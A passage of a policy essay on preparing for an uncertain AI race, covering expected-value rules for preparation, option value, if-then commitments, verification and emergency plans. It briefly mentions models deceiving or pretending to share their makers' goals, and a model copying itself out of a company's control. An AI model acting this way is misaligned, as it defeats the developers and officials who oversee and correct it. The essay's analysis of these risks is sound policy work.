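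Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Whistleblower protection, incident reporting and stronger defences against hackers are "no regrets" measures, while an emergency system for shutting down a rogue AI is a "necessary bet". They recommend starting on both now, but that doesn't settle how much a government should pay for a measure it may never need. Some of the bets also conflict. They suggest removing rules that hold back AI adoption in a stall, but limiting adoption internationally in the precarious precipice, so a government that is unsure which future it faces cannot fully prepare for both.

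Scenarios also go out of date quickly. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had to keep revising its own between August 2024 and April 2025 because AI kept changing. It had started with 25 variables, which would give more than 33 million combinations even if each variable had only two possible values, so any exercise has to leave out nearly all of them. The Ottawa workshop left out the scenario in which AI has matched but not surpassed human ability by 2030, because its organisers thought superintelligence would follow almost at once. If they are wrong, governments may spend years in a situation the workshop did not prepare them for.

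The collection by Kreps and colleagues instead presents separate papers by experts, and its editors left the experts' disagreements unresolved. Kreps advises moving faster, on the assumption that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see roughly how their rivals are doing. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He also thinks haste is already doing harm. Companies that once held models back for months now often give outside testers only days or weeks, and three leading developers have written into their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. A government can't follow both authors on speed, but it can judge whose assumptions look closer to the truth, and on timing the evidence of 2026 supports Brundage.

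Two other contributors question what planners should fear. James Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about small groups using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders may attack a rival because of what they believe about its AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

Kreps and Brundage agree that governments should track computing power. Kreps wants them to reassure each other by auditing chips and monitoring electricity use, while Brundage wants a basis for checking compliance with safety standards. Brundage concedes that counting chips does not show how good the algorithms are. A government could still start counting before deciding whether AGI is two years away or 30.

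## When preparing for an uncertain race is worth its cost

Counting chips is cheap, but for more expensive preparations a government needs a way to compare cost and benefit. The basic rule uses the chance *p* that the race happens, the loss *L* it would cause, and the share *s* of that loss that the preparation would avoid. If *C* is the cost, a government should prepare when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

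Suppose a measure costs 1 point, a race would cause a loss of 100, and the measure would avoid 20 percent of that loss. The measure saves 20 points if the race happens, so it is worth taking if the chance of a race is above 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone who doubts a race will happen can still want to prepare for one.

The rule is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. If human extinction counts as a loss of a million points, a measure that avoids a thousandth of that loss passes whenever the chance is above one in a thousand. Almost every proposal would then pass, even ones that conflict with each other, so a government with limited money also has to ask which measure does the most good for its cost.

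### A race of unknown form

Suppose a race has a 40 percent chance of happening and could take any of ten equally likely forms, so each form has a 4 percent chance. A plan that works against only one form costs 1 point and saves 0.8 points on average, so it isn't worth its cost, even though 40 percent is far above the 5 percent threshold. Buying a plan for every form doesn't help, because ten plans would cost 10 points and save 8 on average.

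A general measure can be much weaker and still be worth its cost. If it avoids only 5 percent of the loss but works in every form the race could take, it saves 2 points on average and costs 1.

Some forms of race are probably more likely than others. A plan for one form is worthwhile if that form has more than a 5 percent chance of happening, which in this example is more than one-eighth of the total chance of a race. Forecasters would therefore need to be only moderately good at picking the form for a specific plan to be worthwhile. Lee's bet on data and Aschenbrenner's on a government project suggest that even this is hard.

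### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A government can also wait until it sees which race is coming. Suppose it can still make the plan for one form of race after a warning, but the late plan is only half as effective. The late plan then avoids 10 points of loss and costs 1 point, a cost the government bears only in the 4 percent of cases where that race is coming. Waiting is worth 0.36 points on average, while acting now loses 0.2. The difference is an example of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

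The same government would gain 3.6 points by waiting on all ten plans and making whichever one it needed. It could also buy the general measure now, because doing one doesn't rule out the other. Buying the general measure now gains 1 point, compared with only 0.6 if the government waits for a warning and gets half the effect.

Acting now becomes better than waiting once a form of the race is likely enough. At a 20 percent chance, acting now gains 3 points and waiting gains 1.8. The two gains are equal at about 9 percent, so between 5 and 9 percent the government should still wait, even though a plan passes the basic rule. If half of all warnings come too late to be useful, the 9 percent threshold falls to about 6.5 percent. If all of them come too late, it falls to 5 percent and there is no reason to wait.

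False warnings also make waiting less attractive, because the government pays for a plan after each one. In the 4 percent example, waiting does more harm than good if the government has a more than 37.5 percent chance of getting a false warning when that race isn't coming.

A government that waits may lose the option of restraining AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible later. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult. One of the five is training a catastrophically dangerous model, which for Barnett includes a model that could help build such a system. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every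 copy is gone. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips as well as large data centres.

Barnett adds that these developments have no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, but people tend to do the opposite. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

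We can use the example to estimate the value of keeping the choice open. Suppose some early research would make any of the ten plans fully effective, instead of half as effective, when a government makes it after a warning. That would save another 10 points in each race, or 4 points on average when cases without a race are included. The research is therefore worth up to 4 points, although it prevents nothing by itself.

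This supports measures that make restraint possible later, which is all that Barnett asks for now. It can't support unlimited spending, because a threshold no one can see would justify spending any amount at any time. Barnett's case therefore depends on the measures costing little and doing little harm. Requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities probably meets that standard. Restricting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power instead could do more harm, since it would strengthen the few companies that own the large data centres.

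### When preparation alarms a rival

A measure can also make the race more likely. Without the general measure, a 40 percent chance of losing 100 points is an average loss of 40 points. If the measure raises the chance to 41 percent, the average loss is 38.95 points plus the measure's cost of 1 point, so the net gain falls from 1 point to 0.05. At 42 percent, the government is 0.9 points worse off than without the measure.

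A small amount of provocation can cancel the benefit of a useful preparation, and nobody can estimate provocation to within a percentage point. A government that isn't sure how a rival will react should prefer preparations that the rival has little reason to fear.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) identify a large American lead in AI as the most concerning provocation. They doubt that such a lead would let the United States overpower a nuclear-armed country but, like Karl Mueller, they warn that a rival might attack because it believed the lead would. Private companies can also cause this fear. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its success as a sign of American state power.

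Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or take steps that would make an attack very difficult to carry out. Promises might fail because the gains from domination could outweigh the embarrassment, or because a later president might want different things from the one who promised. A rival that was certain the United States would win and be hostile would probably not be reassured. But real rivals are unsure of both, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. In the example, any step that lowers the chance of a race by one percentage point is worth 1 point even if it does nothing else.

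Preparing for restraint can provoke a response too. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips before it takes effect, which would make the ban harder to enforce. Barnett also wants export controls to limit how many actors have chipmaking equipment. Werner and The Cairo Review argue that such controls may push China to build its own supply chain. The controls therefore pass the test less easily than the other measures on Barnett's list.

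### Promises that wait for a trigger

An if-then commitment is meant to keep the advantages of waiting without leaving anyone unprepared. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

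In one of Karnofsky's examples, a developer promises to add safeguards if its model could guide a malicious person with no special expertise, perhaps with $50,000 and six months to spend, to a better than 10 percent chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to keep users from getting such help and terrorists from stealing the model. Until then, it would pay for little except testing. People can therefore accept the same promise whether they expect the danger soon or never.

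The Carnegie Endowment essay also describes the idea's limits. Tests can miss some of what a model can do, so Karnofsky would set the trigger some way short of the danger. Voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large profits. The method also suits sudden dangers better than ones that build up through many small incidents. This is a problem if the danger is a race, because companies can speed up a little with each release without ever reaching an obvious trigger.

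Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, whose safety policy contained promises of this kind, and led the revision that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the policy got many departments to work together on stopping users from tricking models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes this would not have happened otherwise, but is unsure that it was worth all the effort.

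The next level of the policy was much harder to meet. It would have required protection against theft by foreign governments, possibly within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without a pause or something close to one. Staff could attempt ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline was far away. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on protecting model weights took effort away from routine security, which helps against many more threats. In the example's terms, Anthropic may have chosen a specific plan when it needed more of the general measure.

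The triggers also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models, because declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold would have forced it to slow down while its competitors carried on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the threshold. His admission is more believable because it is awkward to make about an employer. Outside evaluators could relieve some of the pressure, but a company that expected strict evaluators might promise less.

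Evidence can also stay unclear for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and thinks a company that paused alone while in it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

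*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues instead from similar facts that companies should pause now, as if they had promised to. It suggests that a person writing triggers for a pause in 2020 might have chosen deceptive behaviour, or a model that pretends to share its makers' goals. Models have since done such things or come close. Karnofsky might reply that a trigger written in 2020 was likely to be bad. But if developers revise every trigger as they approach it, the promise has no effect when it is most needed. A law could fix this by taking the decision away from the company, as Amodei's proposed rules would.

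### Research, channels, plans and crash programmes

Verification research does well under all the extensions of the rule. It is useful in several forms of race, since American regulators could use much of it even if the United States kept its lead, protected its models from theft and needed no treaty for a while. It is also hard to postpone. Scher and Thiergart name some methods that need an early start, including data centres that both sides trust and chips that can run models but not train them. A rival also has little to fear from a better way of checking promises. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for such tools to give society "the option to buy time".

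Incident channels cost even less, since a government mainly has to pay a few officials to run them. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, whether a company or an army caused it. Mengesha's precedents suggest that a channel without a reporting deadline or shared definitions could go unused when it is needed. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard way to classify nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency.

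Emergency plans use few resources until someone has to carry them out. If writing a plan uses up 0.1 points and the plan would still avoid 20 percent of the loss, it is worth writing even if the chance of a race is only half a percent. Mengesha thinks governments and companies have too few such plans because everyone shares the benefit while a few organisations bear the burden. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. Officials would then be unsure how serious the problem was.

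Mengesha proposes a public registry to fill such gaps. A government body would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, power companies and agencies would each file how they would respond and what would trigger that response. Officials could then look for plans that clash and rehearse them together. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry would need money every year, because warning systems decay when nobody maintains them. It would also have to limit false alarms, since people soon stop trusting a system that raises too many.

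A crash programme to build AGI is a much larger risk. Suppose it costs 10 points and halves the loss from the form of race it was designed for. If that form accounts for the entire 40 percent chance of a race, the average net benefit is 10 points. If it is only one of ten equally likely forms, the average net loss is 8 points. Even in the favourable case, the benefit disappears if the programme raises the chance of a race from 40 to 60 percent, which is plausible when a rival would see the programme as an attempt at domination.

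Supporters of a crash programme to build AGI can reply that it can't wait for a warning, since a country that starts late may never catch up. But it is the hardest preparation to undo, because the AGI it builds may be the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that the United States should stop authoritarian states from dominating the world with AI, but still advises the leaders of any government project to keep open the option of giving up on building AGI quickly. To keep that option, they would need a procedure for pausing and a plan for negotiating with rivals before the project began. The Manhattan Project had neither when Germany turned out to have no bomb.

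### When no probability is credible

All these calculations require a probability, and experts disagree too much about AI for any single figure to be convincing. Robust decision making is a method for such cases. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) says that analysts use it in water planning, energy and coastal protection, where people do not know or cannot agree how likely the outcomes are. The analysts test each strategy in hundreds of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it, rather than choosing the best strategy for the most likely future.

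The table is a small example using the invented numbers. It gives the points lost in four futures, including the cost of preparing. Form A is one of the ten forms, and the effects of different measures add up.

| Strategy | No race | Form A, no warning | Another form, with a warning | Another form, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Plan now for form A | 1 | 81 | 101 | 101 |
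| Wait for a warning, then plan | 0 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| General measure now | 1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| General measure now, then plan after a warning | 1 | 96 | 87 | 96 |

The strategy in the last row is the best, or within a point of the best, in three of the four futures. It does badly if form A arrives without warning, in which case the plan for form A would have saved another 15 points. An analyst would ask what would have to happen to bring that future about, and whether anyone could detect it earlier. If that future seemed plausible enough, the government could buy the plan for form A as well.

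The table leaves out the possibility that the general measure itself provokes a race that would not have happened otherwise. In that case, a government that prepared would lose 96 points, compared with zero if it had done nothing. More preparation of the same kind would not fix this, so the government would have to change the measure, perhaps by inviting the rival to take part.

Critics can object that the method implicitly brings probabilities back in, because whoever chooses the futures decides what counts. If the table had a separate column for each of the nine other forms, the plan for form A would look much worse, although none of its results would have changed. The criticism is fair, and it means the method can't replace judgment. But people who can't agree on a probability can still see the list of futures and argue about what is missing. Mengesha makes a similar point about companies,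 which may never agree on how likely a disaster is but can still tell each other how they would respond to one.

### Whether unused preparations are wasted

A plan that only just passes the 5 percent test will go unused 19 times out of 20, so its critics will usually be able to say afterwards that the race never came. That doesn't make the plan a mistake, just as fire insurance isn't a mistake when the house never burns down. This argument justifies spending money on a threat that doesn't appear, but not rushing tests or helping to cause a race.

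Successful prevention looks like a false alarm, a problem often called the prevention paradox. Suppose an incident channel cuts the chance of a race from 40 percent to 30. A race probably won't happen, and people may then conclude that the channel was unnecessary. But supporters can't credit the channel every time there is no race. The chance of avoiding a race is 70 percent with the channel and 60 percent without it, so the channel prevents a race in only one of every seven cases where none happens.

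The absence of a race is therefore very weak evidence for either side. The rival's records can be better evidence, as they were for the German bomb, but they may stay secret for decades. Until they are released, a government can look at how often officials used a channel, or whether a rehearsal exposed faults that officials then fixed.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, answers the charge of waste differently in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He points out that safety research takes time. He argues that if people survive some realistic cases only by slowing AI down, rejecting any attempt to slow it in effect means deciding that in those cases "our plan is to die". He wants governments to start by "building the brakes", so that they could slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

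Carlsmith accepts that the effort may fail, especially between the United States and China. But whether it is worth trying depends on how much a little more effort would improve the odds, and whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere. This is the basic rule with the share of the loss avoided treated as uncertain. Carlsmith also applies it to AI safety research, and disagrees with campaigners who would abandon that research to work only for a ban.

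Slowing AI development would also make people wait longer for the benefits of safe superintelligence. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the annual risk of a civilisation-ending disaster from other causes at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks a few years of research could easily meet that threshold, though several decades might not. Bostrom, counting only people alive today and assuming a higher death rate, also finds that long delays are rarely justified.

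A pause might not hold for much longer than that anyway, because algorithms would keep improving. In one estimate that Carlsmith cites, every eight months these improvements halve the computing power that developers need. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Governments could prevent this only by limiting research, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require frightening.

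Governments that agreed to halt AI development would also need a way to let it resume. Inside one country, a regulator can inspect a company's secrets and approve its next model without revealing them to its competitors. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would make this much harder for an international body that had to approve both American and Chinese models. The simplest solution is to approve nothing, but governments may be less willing to sign an agreement that gives them no way to start again.

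Carlsmith also lists harms that would count as provocation or worse in the earlier example. A single project with the power to enforce restraint on everyone else could abuse it, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. These harms are reasons to choose carefully among ways to slow AI development, but they give little support to having none, since a government that can't slow down can only keep going if it discovers that the danger is real.
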